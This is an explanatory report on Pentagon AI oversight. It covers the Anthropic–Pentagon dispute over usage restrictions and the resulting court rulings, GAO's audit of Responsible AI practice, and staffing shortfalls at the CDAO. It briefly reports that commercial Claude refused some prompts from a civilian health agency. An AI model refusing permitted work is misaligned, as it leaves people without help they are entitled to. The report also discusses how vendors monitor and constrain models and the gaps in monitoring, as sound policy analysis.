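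The technical reasons fit the older meaning of Responsible AI well. A developer that tests a model and finds it can't do a job reliably helps the buyer define the model's uses. The political reasons are easier for the Pentagon to reject, because in a democracy legislators and courts are normally responsible for fixing outdated surveillance law.

Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, argued that no single private company should set the rules for the US military. If every vendor had its own list of forbidden missions, a commander might have to check several contracts before using a system. The Pentagon also said it didn't intend to use Claude for the two disputed purposes, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The dispute therefore seems to be more about who sets the rules than about any planned operation.

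Anthropic limits Claude by training it to behave in certain ways, running software that monitors its use, and setting a usage policy. In Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, the monitoring software could record risk scores but couldn't intervene, and Anthropic couldn't see the scores. The usage policy was a contractual promise that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce. So neither the software nor the policy could have stopped Claude in the middle of a mission, although its training could still have led it to refuse a request.

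In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. Holland & Knight expects "any lawful use" terms to clash with the safety guardrails in many commercial products, and suggests that vendors may need separate products for the military. Anthropic already had such a product, Claude Gov, but that didn't settle the dispute.

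### The designations

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors hadn't raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that shuts a company out of defense contracts. Or he might obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to supply what national defense needs.

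The two threats don't fit together. One treats Claude as too dangerous to use and the other as too important to do without.

Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days, a deadline that would have fallen on 2 September.

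Michael set out the official justification in a four-page memorandum. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives his main reasons:

- Anthropic had refused to allow all lawful uses.
- It could alter the model's guardrails and its weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves.
- One of its executives had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which made Michael doubt whether the company might cause its software to stop working. Anthropic suggested that this episode was a misunderstanding. Media reports in the court record linked it to the capture of Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president, on 3 January.

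The Pentagon had some reason to worry about the second point, since a customer can't easily tell what a vendor changed between versions. But it had long known about the two restrictions, and while they were in place it had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. It identified no supply-chain risk from the company until March 2026, after the ultimatum had expired.

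### Two courts and two rulings

Hegseth used two statutes, so the dispute went to two courts. According to Anthropic's appeal brief (2026), a federal district court in California heard the challenge to the designation under section 3252 of the defense code, while the appeals court for the D.C. Circuit heard the challenge under section 4713, part of a 2018 law on supply-chain security.

On 27 August the California court ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. It held that the government had retaliated against protected speech, denied the company a hearing before punishing it, and gone beyond what section 3252 allows. By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had a back door into deployed systems, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining justification was a lack of trust, which it attributed partly to Anthropic's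 criticism in the press. The court pointed out that the Pentagon had kept negotiating a contract after the designation and was still discussing work involving Anthropic's newer Mythos model. It also said that the Pentagon could still choose a different vendor.

The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the 2018 law covers the risk that anyone might "manipulate" a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. He reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the department can't rely on AI systems "trapped in amber".

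Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The statute lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage", and she took "manipulate" to mean hostile and deceptive acts rather than a contractor's open enforcement of its terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk being labelled a national security threat.

The rulings can coexist partly because the definition in section 3252 is narrower. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions on that section. But the courts disagree about why the government acted. The California court saw the action as punishment for criticism, whereas the D.C. Circuit saw it as a response to a refused contract term.

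The record partly supports both explanations. Hegseth's ultimatum was about a contract term, and a company that accepted the term would presumably have escaped the penalty. But Anthropic's refusal explains only why the Pentagon would stop buying from it, not why Hegseth also told defense contractors to end all business with the company, including business that had nothing to do with the military.

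### The rehearing request and the new vendors

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. A week later, as Vincent reported, 17 former national security officials from both parties' administrations filed a brief in support. They called the justification a pretext because the department had announced the penalty on social media before preparing a formal case for it. They also argued that the department had never explained how it could lawfully conduct mass domestic surveillance.

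The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to a rehearing, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. The court had not yet decided when he wrote, so the section 4713 designation stood.

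By 1 May 2026 the Pentagon had agreements with eight other suppliers for AI on classified networks: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX. Having several suppliers strengthens Michael's position in one respect, because the department is less exposed to any one supplier's rules. But the department also has more products to check, and may learn less about some of them. Harper reports that Tenaglia's guidance acknowledges that contractors further from a model's original developer can generally supply less information about it.

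The Pentagon has more suppliers now, but it may not have replaced Claude. Toh and Mullins wrote in late October, almost eight weeks after the removal deadline, that it was still unclear whether the military had found an adequate substitute.

### More work for the Pentagon's own checks

When a vendor stops limiting how its AI is used, any check on unsuitable uses has to come from the law or from the department. The law provides some checks, since "any lawful use" doesn't permit indiscriminate attacks and the Pentagon's lawyers still review autonomous weapons. But a use can be lawful and still unsuitable. For example, the law of war doesn't stop an office from summarising maintenance records with a model that regularly gets part numbers wrong.

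Without a vendor's rules on use, the department's reviewers have more unsuitable uses to catch. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that staff propose 100 uses for which a model is unsuitable. The vendor's rules exclude 60, and the reviewers catch 70% of the remaining 40, so 12 go ahead. Without the vendor's rules, the reviewers face all 100, and if they still catch 70%, 30 go ahead. To get back to 12, they would have to catch 88% while examining two and a half times as many cases.

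These numbers are invented, and the effect was probably much smaller in Anthropic's case. The company had kept only two restrictions and couldn't enforce them, and its customer said it had no plans to do either of the things they prohibited. The effect would be larger with vendors whose ordinary commercial policies rule out many more uses.

The department may also lose information about how models behave and fail. In an email on 15 January, Amodei told Michael that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of this behavior in its own models. The department could reject such limits and still require vendors to share what they know. Tenaglia's templates already require vendors to document their models' neutrality, and similar wording could have them report which tasks a model does badly.

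The dispute may make vendors less forthcoming, though. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests contractors may become more careful about publicising disagreements with the department. They could still warn officials in private, but a vendor that has watched Anthropic lose its contracts may hesitate to say that its own product isn't ready for a lawful mission.

Even before the designation, some of the military's own scholars were concerned about oversight. In January, Annett and Giordano (2026) of the National Defense University argued in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that the department was promoting AI at scale faster than it was developing norms and accountability. Toh and Mullins say the military has limited ability to oversee AI models because it mostly rents access to commercial ones. They want the government to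 pay to build its own oversight expertise.

Katsas's point about retraining applies to every vendor, including those that accept "any lawful use", because each new version may behave differently from the last. The Pentagon can't learn what has changed from a contract clause, so its testers would have to check every release. Hegseth's 30-day target adds to that work.

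## What the GAO audit examined and found

The Pentagon's capacity to check its AI is hard to judge from outside, and the best public evidence is GAO's audit of 14 October 2026 (GAO-27-107837). The auditors examined ten AI projects from different parts of the department and the office that leads its Responsible AI programme. Most of the office's posts were empty, and the projects only partly followed the Pentagon's guidelines.

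### How GAO did the audit

In a 2024 report accompanying its defense authorization bill for fiscal year 2025, the Senate asked GAO to review how the Pentagon implements and oversees its guidance on responsible AI. The audit ran from September 2024 to October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny, so it had been under way for about 16 months when Hegseth issued the January strategy. The auditors mostly examined the programme he inherited.

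Much of the evidence on the ten projects comes from a survey. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives its dates as 12 June to 14 August 2025. GAO asked ten components about one "use case" each, meaning a specific scenario in which the component employs AI. The ten were:

- all five of the department's military services: the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force and Marine Corps
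- three agencies: the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency
- two combatant commands: Special Operations Command and Cyber Command.

The respondents were officials involved in building the projects, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some projects identify targets automatically, process surveillance data or help with tactical decisions. GAO also heard from officials outside the survey, including CDAO staff and members of the Joint Staff, which was not one of the ten components.

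The findings describe several different moments, and most of the information came from the department itself:

| Finding | Period it describes | Who supplied the information |
|---|---|---|
| The Working Council stopped meeting | Late 2024 to August 2025 | CDAO officials |
| Practices in ten AI projects | June to August 2025 | One official per component |
| Three of ten posts filled | February 2026 | CDAO officials |
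| 378 AI uses | February 2026 | CDAO officials |
| 29 of 64 tasks unfinished | April 2026 | CDAO records |

GAO's summaries of the ten projects include information up to March 2026, but its survey closed almost five months before the January strategy and almost four months before GenAI.mil opened. The survey closed on the same day the Pentagon moved the CDAO under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. The answers therefore can't show how Hegseth's drive for speed affected oversight, and are more useful as a baseline.

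GAO warns that the survey can't be generalised to the whole department. The ten projects surveyed are less than 3% of the 378 uses officials had counted by February 2026, and GAO did not choose them to be representative. Even a random sample of ten would be too small for a useful estimate. If three of ten randomly chosen projects had some problem, the 95% confidence interval for the department would run from about 7% to 65%. To estimate such a share to within ten percentage points, GAO would need a random sample of nearly 80.

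A small survey is better at showing that a problem exists than how common it is. If three officials don't know whether anyone will monitor their systems, those are three gaps regardless of the other 368 uses. The respondents were also describing their own projects and had some reason to make them look good, so their unflattering answers are probably more trustworthy than their flattering ones.

### Three people in ten posts

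In a 2023 resourcing memorandum, the Pentagon authorised ten posts for the Responsible AI Division, including an AI ethicist. The division was also to have expertise in systems engineering and programme management, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026). In February 2026 the division had three people. The CDAO was restructuring at the time, and its officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies or add staff.

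According to Bureaucracy Times, GAO does not identify the seven vacant posts, so the count doesn't show which skills are missing. This matters because the team is small and its posts aren't interchangeable. An ethicist might work out what "appropriate judgment" requires of someone using a targeting tool, and a systems engineer might turn that into a design that a tester can check. A programme manager could chase the offices that are late with their tasks but probably couldn't do either of those jobs.

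Even filling all ten posts might not be enough. The Pentagon chose that number in 2023, before it gave chatbots to its whole workforce and planned to have AI agents help manage battles. The need has probably grown since.

However, other people in the department work on Responsible AI besides the three staff. The CDAO's Policy Branch and its Capabilities and Development Branch share the work, and the components have their own Responsible AI leads. A component with a capable lead and good testers may rarely need help from the central office.

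Officials surveyed by GAO said they could incorporate AI more responsibly if they had better access to expertise on the guidelines, or to staff who know them. This is some evidence that components need such help. Although it is only the officials' opinion, and people tend to say yes when asked whether they want more help, they were building the systems and so were in a good position to know what they lacked. Alissa Czyz, who directed the audit, told NPR that three was "a very small number of folks" for a department-wide responsibility.

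### The council that stopped meeting

The components are supposed to help one another through the Working Council, but CDAO officials acknowledged to GAO that it stopped meeting in late 2024 and didn't resume until August 2025. They said other work had taken priority, including a toolkit for generative AI. EconoTimes also mentions a government-wide effort to manage AI risks among those priorities.

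Both projects sound like Responsible AI work, so the officials had not dropped the subject. They may have had too few people to write guidance and run the council at the same time. Still, a meeting needs little more than an agenda, an invitation and someone to take notes. An office that goes most of a year without holding one is either extremely short of staff or doesn't think the meetings are worth much, and GAO's account is consistent with both.

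The meetings stopped before Hegseth took office in January 2025 and resumed before he issued the strategy in January 2026, so the strategy can't have caused the lapse.

Officials from four components told GAO that during the gap they ran into problems that "would have benefited from collaboration". Bot Mutiny gives the examples of the Joint Staff, which had trouble coordinating its work on the Pathway, and the Air Force, which struggled to learn what other components were doing while it built its own governance structure.

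One would expect these difficulties in a federated system, where components can save a lot of effort by borrowing solutions from one another. The officials did not cite measured delays, though, and they could contact one another directly. But an Air Force official may not know that the Navy dealt with the same question last year, and a regular meeting is an easy way to find out.

The council still has no charter to set its roles, responsibilities and meeting schedule, and GAO says it "is at risk of lapsing again". Its original assignment, drafting the Pathway, ended in 2022. Without a charter, no rule requires the council to keep meeting.

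A charter would make missed meetings visible to the council's members and to anyone auditing the programme, but it wouldn't guarantee useful meetings. If three people have to run the council, answer the components' questions and write guidance, they may hold the meetings on schedule but prepare for them badly.

### The 29 unfinished tasks

By April 2026 the Pentagon had completed 35 of the Pathway's 64 tasks, or about 55%. Bureaucracy Times compares this with targets that the department had set for itself in its strategic management plan for fiscal year 2025. Converted into whole tasks, the targets look like this:

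| End of fiscal year | Target | Tasks needed, out of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 56% | 36 |
| September 2025 | 76% | 49 |
| September 2026 | 84% | 54 |

In April 2026 the department was still one task short of its September 2024 target and 14 short of its September 2025 target. To meet the last target, due five months later, it would have had to finish 19 more tasks, or nearly four a month. It had averaged less than one a month since 2022, and at that pace it would finish the Pathway around the middle of 2029.

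The April count could mean that the department met or nearly met its 2024 target and then made almost no progress for a year and a half, or that it was behind from the start and kept working slowly. The Joint Staff's trouble coordinating its tasks while the council wasn't meeting fits the first explanation, but one component's experience isn't enough to establish it.

The number 29 is also only a rough measure of the work left, since an unfinished task may be nearly done or not yet begun. The count comes from the CDAO's records, which may be out of date because the components carry out many of the tasks. Some tasks may also have become less relevant since Hegseth ordered the CDAO to bring existing AI policy into line with his strategy. If so, the Pentagon could sensibly revise or drop them, but it should do so openly rather than leave them on the list.

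The tasks also vary greatly in size. A component can choose a Responsible AI lead, one of the early tasks, by adding a duty to somebody's existing job. Developing tools that work at every stage of a system's life takes much more work. Counting tasks doesn't measure these differences, so 55% of the tasks could be far more or far less than 55% of the work.

A more serious question is whether the 35 finished tasks changed anything. According to Bureaucracy Times, GAO found that the CDAO tracked whether tasks were completed but had no metrics for the implementation of Responsible AI itself. For example, the CDAO can mark a testing guide as complete when it is published, even if no project team ever opens it. To judge the guide's effect, the office would need data on the systems, such as how many had a recent test report when they went into service, or how many the department had corrected or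 withdrawn after finding a fault. Such measures would also have given project leaders something to report each month besides the speed and usage that Hegseth asked for in January 2026.

### What the ten officials reported

The survey gives a rare look at practice inside individual projects. GAO's main results, as Bot Mutiny, NPR and EconoTimes report them, were these:

| Answer | Number out of ten |
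|---|---|
| At least one step to apply the governance tenet | 10 |
| Oversight bodies established in guidance, or steps toward them | 9 |
| Steps toward oversight activities in guidance | 7 |
| Continuous monitoring expected after deployment | 7 |
| Not known whether there will be continuous monitoring | 3 |
| Risks identified in an operational environment | 6 |
| No requirements matching the Responsible AI tenets | 4 |

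The governance results at the top of the table are fairly encouraging. Every component had done something about governance, and nine had at least begun to set up bodies to oversee AI. These results may also apply more widely than the others, because the survey covered all five services and a body that a service sets up in its guidance would normally oversee more than one project.

Taking "steps toward" an oversight body can mean doing very little, and a body described in guidance may exist only on paper, as the Working Council did during the months when it didn't meet. Nine components had taken steps toward a body but only seven toward oversight activities, so at least two had begun to set up a body without taking steps toward the work it would do, presumably reviews and checks.

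The missing requirements are probably the survey's most important finding, because contractors have to meet the requirements and testers check against them. For example, the requirements for a target-recognition tool might specify the range at which it must detect a vehicle but not how often it may mistake a bus for an armored carrier. A contractor could then deliver a tool that constantly makes this mistake and still meet every requirement. A tester might notice the problem but would have no agreed standard for failing the tool.

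The Pentagon anticipated this problem in 2021, when it made including Responsible AI in requirements one of its six tenets. Four years later, four of the ten officials reported that their projects had not done so.

A project might still have sound requirements that nobody labelled as Responsible AI. Engineers were setting error limits long before the Pentagon had ethical principles for AI, and an official who doesn't know the tenets well might not notice that a requirement matches them. A requirement written before 2021 could also match the tenets only by coincidence. GAO's finding is therefore better evidence that the tenets had not influenced these four projects than that their systems are unsafe.

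The three "don't know" answers concern what happens after a system enters service. Testing before deployment isn't enough for AI, because a model's accuracy depends on how closely its working conditions resemble its training data. A model trained mostly on pictures of vehicles in deserts may do well in tests and then make many more mistakes in a forest or after snow. The enemy may also change how it paints or hides its vehicles. Unless somebody regularly compares the model's answers with what was actually there, users may learn that its accuracy has dropped only from a serious mistake.

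Czyz told NPR that some of the projects were at an early stage, and their teams may have answered "don't know" because they hadn't planned that far ahead. For autonomous weapons that need senior review, Directive 3000.09 requires officials to check before fielding that there is a way to monitor the weapon, so someone would have to settle the question eventually. Settling it early is better, because a team has to record a model's answers to compare them with the truth, and adding this to a finished product can be expensive.

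The early stage of some projects is a weaker excuse for missing requirements. Officials normally write requirements near the beginning, so an early project should already have the tenets in its requirements, unless it is too new to have any requirements.

The seven who expected monitoring may not get it either, because the work may be other people's responsibility by then and other budgets may seem more urgent.

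### Whether finding risks is a bad sign

NPR leads its account of the survey with the six officials whose teams had identified risks in using their systems in an operational environment. Finding risks is one of the main purposes of oversight, so this is less alarming than it may sound. A team that finds that its target recogniser fails in fog can warn the operators or retrain the model. The other four officials said that their offices had identified no such risks. Their systems may be simple and safe, or too new to have been tried in realistic conditions, or perhaps nobody has looked properly, which would be worse than having a list of known problems.

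Whether teams act on the risks they find matters more. The worst combination would be a project with known risks, no requirements that address them and no monitoring to detect whether they get worse. The totals don't establish that any of the ten projects was in this position. Six officials had identified risks and four projects had no matching requirements, so anywhere from none to all four of those projects could have had known risks.

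The officials may not have felt obliged to follow the tenets closely. Czyz told NPR that they came from "a memo", which is less formal than a department instruction, although the department had signalled that it wanted them implemented. A project leader with a tight schedule could reasonably treat them as advice. The central office is therefore more important, because people are more likely to follow advice if somebody explains it and checks whether they took it.

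### Obstacles in the Marine Corps and the Air Force

Two of the responses describe obstacles that a willing project team can't easily remove by itself.

The Marine Corps reported that tools for Responsible AI were not available in the classified environment. Secret networks are separate from ordinary ones, and software generally needs a security approval before it can run on them. A team working on a classified project may therefore be unable to use an existing tool on the project's data. This gap matters because much of the military's intelligence and targeting work is classified, and mistakes in that work can cost lives. It has mattered more since January 2026, when Hegseth decided to offer commercial AI models at all classification levels.

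The Air Force reported that its industry partners' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. This makes the principle of traceability hard to meet, because the Air Force can't give auditors information that vendors don't share with it.

Testers can partly get around this without access to the algorithm by running the model on a few thousand images whose contents they already know and counting its mistakes. But if they don't know what data the vendor used for training, they can't be sure that it didn't include some of the test images. A model can score very well on images it was trained on and much worse on new ones. Testers can reduce this risk by collecting fresh images, which takes time and money.

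The CDAO could do much about the Marine Corps's problem itself by getting the tools approved for secret networks and helping teams use them. A larger staff would make that easier. More staff would help the Air Force less, because its problem depends on what the Pentagon demands when it signs a contract. A Responsible AI expert could tell the contracting officer what information to ask for, but the vendor would still have to agree to provide it.

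### What 378 uses and three people amount to

If the division's three staff split the 378 reported uses of AI evenly, each would have 126. With all ten posts filled, each would have about 38. Assuming 230 working days a year and no other duties, each person could spend less than two days a year on each use with three staff, or about six days with ten.

The Pentagon's federated model leaves most of the work to the components, so the Pentagon never planned to inspect every AI system from the center. The ratio shows that it couldn't, since two days would be far too short to test a system for recognising targets, and six wouldn't be much better. But writing a guide takes about as long for 400 uses as for 40, so a small office could in principle serve a very large number of projects if its guidance was good and the components had capable people to apply it.

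The number of uses is also uncertain. EconoTimes reports that CDAO officials compiled the 378 from data available in February 2026, were seeking more information, and thought the true total was probably higher. If the real total were 500, each of the three would have about 167 uses. GAO's 2022 audit found that the Pentagon's initial inventory of AI activities was also incomplete because it left out classified ones.

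More fundamentally, the number of use cases is a poor measure of how much oversight they need. A chatbot that two million people consult in a week may count as one use case, and so may a program that helps a single office predict when a pump will fail. A list with a few hundred entries also clearly doesn't include every agent that staff have built on GenAI.mil. A use that could kill somebody needs much more attention than one that sorts invoices, so three experts who spent most of their time on the 20 most dangerous projects would probably do more good than ten who divided theirs equally among all 378.

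The ratio also leaves out much of the division's other work, since its staff are supposed to help speed up adoption as well as oversee it, and the Pathway has unfinished tasks. The survey responses are therefore a better guide to whether the office is too small. In a federated system that worked well, each project team would know the tenets, have tools that run on its network and be able to reach an expert. Several of the ten teams lacked at least one of these.

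### Two recommendations

GAO made two recommendations to the Secretary of Defense, both for the CDAO to carry out. The first was to issue a charter for the Working Council that defines its roles, responsibilities and meeting frequency. The second was to address the workforce needs of the Responsible AI Division, to help the Pentagon meet its objectives. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out earlier recommendations on AI, including one from GAO on defining the AI workforce.

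The charter is by far the easier of the two and needs no new money or posts. The council already exists and is meeting again, so the CDAO mostly needs to write down who does what and how often the council meets, and get the components to agree.

The workforce recommendation is harder to carry out but easier to satisfy on paper. GAO asked the CDAO to act on workforce needs but did not require it to fill seven posts. The office could also borrow experts from the components, hire contractors or move some of the division's duties elsewhere. Some of these options might work well, but the CDAO could also decide that it now needs only three people and declare the problem solved. For the recommendation to make much difference, the office would first have to work out what help the components need and then show that somebody is providing it.

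The Pentagon told GAO by email that it agreed with both recommendations. This seems inconsistent with what CDAO officials had told the auditors about their vacancies. The agreement doesn't make clear whether the department has changed its mind or plans to address the problem without filling the posts.

GAO confirmed to NPR that the Pentagon had carried out neither recommendation as of 22 October, but that was only eight days after publication, too soon to indicate reluctance. NPR asked the Pentagon when it planned to act and received no response. Two days later EconoTimes reported that GAO listed both recommendations as open, with no completion date. The department's record suggests it may not act quickly even on recommendations it accepts, since it is still working on one of those it accepted in 2022.

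## Why the oversight office is short of staff and authority

The Responsible AI Division lacks staff, authority and independence, and most of these problems are older than the January strategy. Seven of its posts are empty. Filling them would not give the division the power to make the Army change a system, and it would still work for officials whom Hegseth judges on how fast they deliver AI.

### The departures of 2025

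The CDAO as a whole lost many leaders and technical staff in the first months of Trump's second term, according to officials who spoke anonymously to DefenseScoop for *CDAO’s future uncertain as slew of top leaders and tech staffers depart*. One official said the office was "clearly in crisis". Those who left included the heads of mission analytics and of command-and-control work, the leader of a series of experiments, and the director of the Defense Digital Service along with her team.

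The acting deputy for acquisitions and assurance had the job closest to oversight among the departures that DefenseScoop names. Assurance means establishing that a system is reliable, controllable and lawful. Most of the others who left had been building or fielding technology, so the departures look more like a general loss of staff than a purge of the people who check AI.

Some staff left through the deferred-resignation programme, a government-wide offer that let civilian employees resign but stay on the payroll for some months. The department approved about 22,000 people in the first round and ran a second in April 2025. Others chose to leave. A defense official said many of the personnel changes matched staff better to the office's functions. A spokesperson wouldn't say how many people had taken the offer.

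The CDAO also abolished its chief technology officer's directorate, which had a budget of more than $340 million in fiscal year 2024. An official quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon’s AI office eliminates CTO directorate in pursuit of ‘efficiencies’* said closing it had little effect because the other directorates had their own technical staff. The official didn't explain where the abolished directorate's people and money had gone.

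Emil Michael, the under secretary now in charge of the CDAO, explains the departures differently. He said in December 2025 that good people left because the office "wasn't moving to capability", meaning that its work wasn't turning into tools that troops could use (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon AI chief departing to work on Golden Dome effort*). But he had joined the Pentagon only on 20 May that year, after many of these people had left, and he admitted that he knew the earlier history from outside. His explanation also fits frustrated engineers better than people whose job was to write guidance on testing.

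Michael also said that people who are good at AI can earn a lot more in private industry, so he has to persuade them that the mission is worth it. This applies to both groups, because a company will pay as well for someone who can find the flaws in a frontier model as for someone who can build products with it.

The Responsible AI Division seems to have lost people again in 2026. Kane and Chaudhry write that it began building clearer testing processes that spring, then lost staff to the deferred-resignation programme and an order to return to the office. They don't say how many. GAO counted three people in the division in February, so if the losses came later, it may have shrunk to one or two unless it also hired. But both rounds of the programme that DefenseScoop describes were over by mid-April 2025, so some of the people Kane and Chaudhry describe may have agreed to leave a year earlier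 and already been missing from GAO's count.

### Recruits for AI, but perhaps not for oversight

CDAO officials expected to leave the seven vacancies empty during the restructuring, even though the posts formally exist and the special hiring and pay authorities that Hegseth invoked in January 2026 seem well suited to filling them. Slow hiring rules therefore explain little of the shortage, which leaves money and priorities as the remaining explanations.

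Tucker (2026), in *Pentagon recruiting new tech talent for AI implementation*, describes a Pentagon "War Force" of young recruits who will serve for two years, with access to "policymaking and national-scale impact". The word "implementation" in the title suggests that most will help to deploy AI, although some may work on oversight, given the promised access to policymaking. Two years is also a short time for this kind of work, because a recruit who waits most of a year for a security clearance will have little more than a year left for classified projects.

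The department may not be able to find out how many of its new AI staff test or oversee systems. In December 2023 GAO reported that the Pentagon couldn't fully identify who was in its AI workforce or which posts needed AI skills. The department had written descriptions of AI jobs but had made nobody responsible for entering them in its personnel databases. In 2024 it promised to do this by September 2026 and to finish defining the workforce by the end of March 2027, but said it needed more money. According to Bot Mutiny, GAO still listed its workforce recommendations as open in May 2026.

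Until it has those codes, the Pentagon could hire a thousand AI specialists without knowing how many of them do any checking. Its pilot programmes for hiring AI talent don't provide that information either, because their metrics include the number of qualified applicants and the time it takes to hire them, but apparently not what the recruits go on to do.

### The move under the Under Secretary

Authority is the power to make other people act. The CDAO depends on it heavily because the components own most of the systems.

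On 14 August 2025 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg made the CDAO report to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering instead of directly to him. He wrote that this would bring strategy, development and implementation together and speed up delivery. The Congressional Research Service called it "an effective demotion". Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said that whatever the intention, the force takes such a move to mean "This isn't a priority".

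The critics can cite the Defense Innovation Unit as a precedent. The unit reported to the same under secretary before Congress had its director report directly to the Secretary, and senior officials reportedly said the earlier arrangement had "impeded its influence".

Andrew Mapes, the senior CDAO official, told Federal News Network in May 2026 that the move had made AI "more prominent". He said the CDAO no longer has to run its own business office and can concentrate on delivering tools. Michael had also cut the department's list of critical technologies from 14 to six and kept AI on it. Mapes was unlikely to criticise his superiors in public, but the rapid spread of GenAI.mil, which the Pentagon launched less than four months after the move, supports his view.

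Shanahan and Mapes were both talking about how much the department cares about AI in general. Placing the CDAO under an under secretary could easily have made AI more prominent while weakening its overseers, who need someone senior to back them when a service disagrees. Suppose the CDAO wants the Air Force to delay a targeting tool because the vendor won't explain how it trained the model. Before August 2025, the CDAO could take this straight to the Deputy Secretary, the Pentagon's second-ranking official. Now it first has to persuade the under secretary, whose own job includes delivering AI quickly.

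However, the Working Council resumed its meetings in August 2025, the same month as the move. The new arrangement at least didn't prevent the components from coordinating, although the timing doesn't show that the move helped.

Hegseth then gave the CDAO more authority in January 2026, mostly over data. The CDAO can order the release of data, and because test results are data, it could use this power to find out how well a system had performed. But Hegseth's memorandum doesn't let the CDAO order a component to test a system or to withdraw one that failed a test.

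The CDAO has also had a new chief roughly every year:

| Chief | Time in post |
|---|---|
| Craig Martell | 2022 to early 2024 |
| Radha Plumb | April 2024 to January 2025 |
| Douglas Matty | April to December 2025 |
| Andrew Mapes (acting) | From December 2025 |
| Cameron Stanley | In post by June 2026 |

Matty left for Golden Dome, a missile defense project, after about eight months. *CDAO to Move GAMECHANGER Policy Search Tool Onto GenAI.mil* (Smith, 2026) names Stanley as the chief in June. A chief has so little formal power over the services that he or she has to rely on good relations with their leaders, and these take time to build. A service that dislikes a request can also wait for the next chief.

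### Four years without clear roles

The CDAO's authority was already weak when the office still reported to the Deputy Secretary. In November 2024, the Pentagon's inspector general found that the office's roles and responsibilities were "not clearly defined" to the rest of the department. The review covered AI strategy and policy in general rather than Responsible AI in particular, but the CDAO is responsible for both.

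The CDAO's charter was due by 1 June 2022 but was still a draft two years later. Officials blamed the amount of coordination it required and a shortage of staff in the office that publishes such policies. More than 60 official documents still assigned duties to the four organisations that had merged into the CDAO, and the charter drafts would have cancelled or absorbed only six of those documents. The CDAO and the chief information officer also disagreed about what "digital infrastructure" meant, and so about who was in charge of some of it.

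The CDAO conceded that the department might not be getting the full benefits of AI, but blamed the department's "siloed structure" rather than the lack of a traditional implementation plan. The inspectors replied that they had no evidence for this explanation.

The CDAO issued its charter in November 2024, 29 months late. Nine months later, Feinberg moved the office, so the charter needed rewriting. Officials told GAO that they hoped to finish the new version and the directive on the components' roles by April 2027, 20 months after the move.

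The CDAO's main practical aid for Responsible AI is its Responsible AI Toolkit, which helps project teams identify and track where they fall short of the ethical principles. But the office describes the process as "voluntary", so a team in a hurry can skip it, and the CDAO has no obvious way to object.

The White House and Congress have tried to strengthen oversight but haven't settled who is in charge of it. Trump's National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, signed on 5 June 2026, made assurance one of four pillars of national security policy on AI. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the memorandum didn't name an office to do this work or direct any funding to it. In practice, the Responsible AI Division took it on. Congress had authorised a governance subcommittee to assign clear accountability for AI oversight, but Kane and Chaudhry report that by August 2026 its deadline had passed and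 the Pentagon hadn't set it up.

### Checking its own projects

An overseer is independent if it can report bad news without damaging its own interests. DOT&E has some independence because it doesn't build the weapons it judges. The CDAO has much less because it leads the seven pace-setting projects and is also mainly responsible for AI policy and Responsible AI.

Hegseth expects the oversight office to act as what the Department of War memorandum calls a "Wartime CDAO" and to speed up delivery for "pace-pushing leaders". It reports directly to Michael, whose office also runs the Barrier Removal Board.

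If someone in the Responsible AI Division thought Agent Network needed six more weeks of testing, they would take this to the CDAO. To agree, the CDAO would have to report a delay on one of its own projects. If it disagreed, the next person up would be Michael, who wants that project to demonstrate speed. The Deputy Secretary also sees the projects' monthly reports and could step in, but only if he learned about the disagreement.

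There are good reasons to keep builders and overseers together. An adviser who works alongside a project team will hear about problems much earlier than an outside inspector, and can suggest fixes while they are still easy to make. A separate office with three staff might be ignored. The Pentagon designed its Responsible AI division around this idea and gave it both jobs.

Hegseth inherited the double role but changed the incentives that go with it. The department's earlier targets for finishing the Responsible AI tasks had given managers at least one oversight number to meet, but the monthly reports he introduced focus on speed. If a CDAO manager has to choose between finishing a testing guide and releasing a model this month, only the model is likely to appear in the report.

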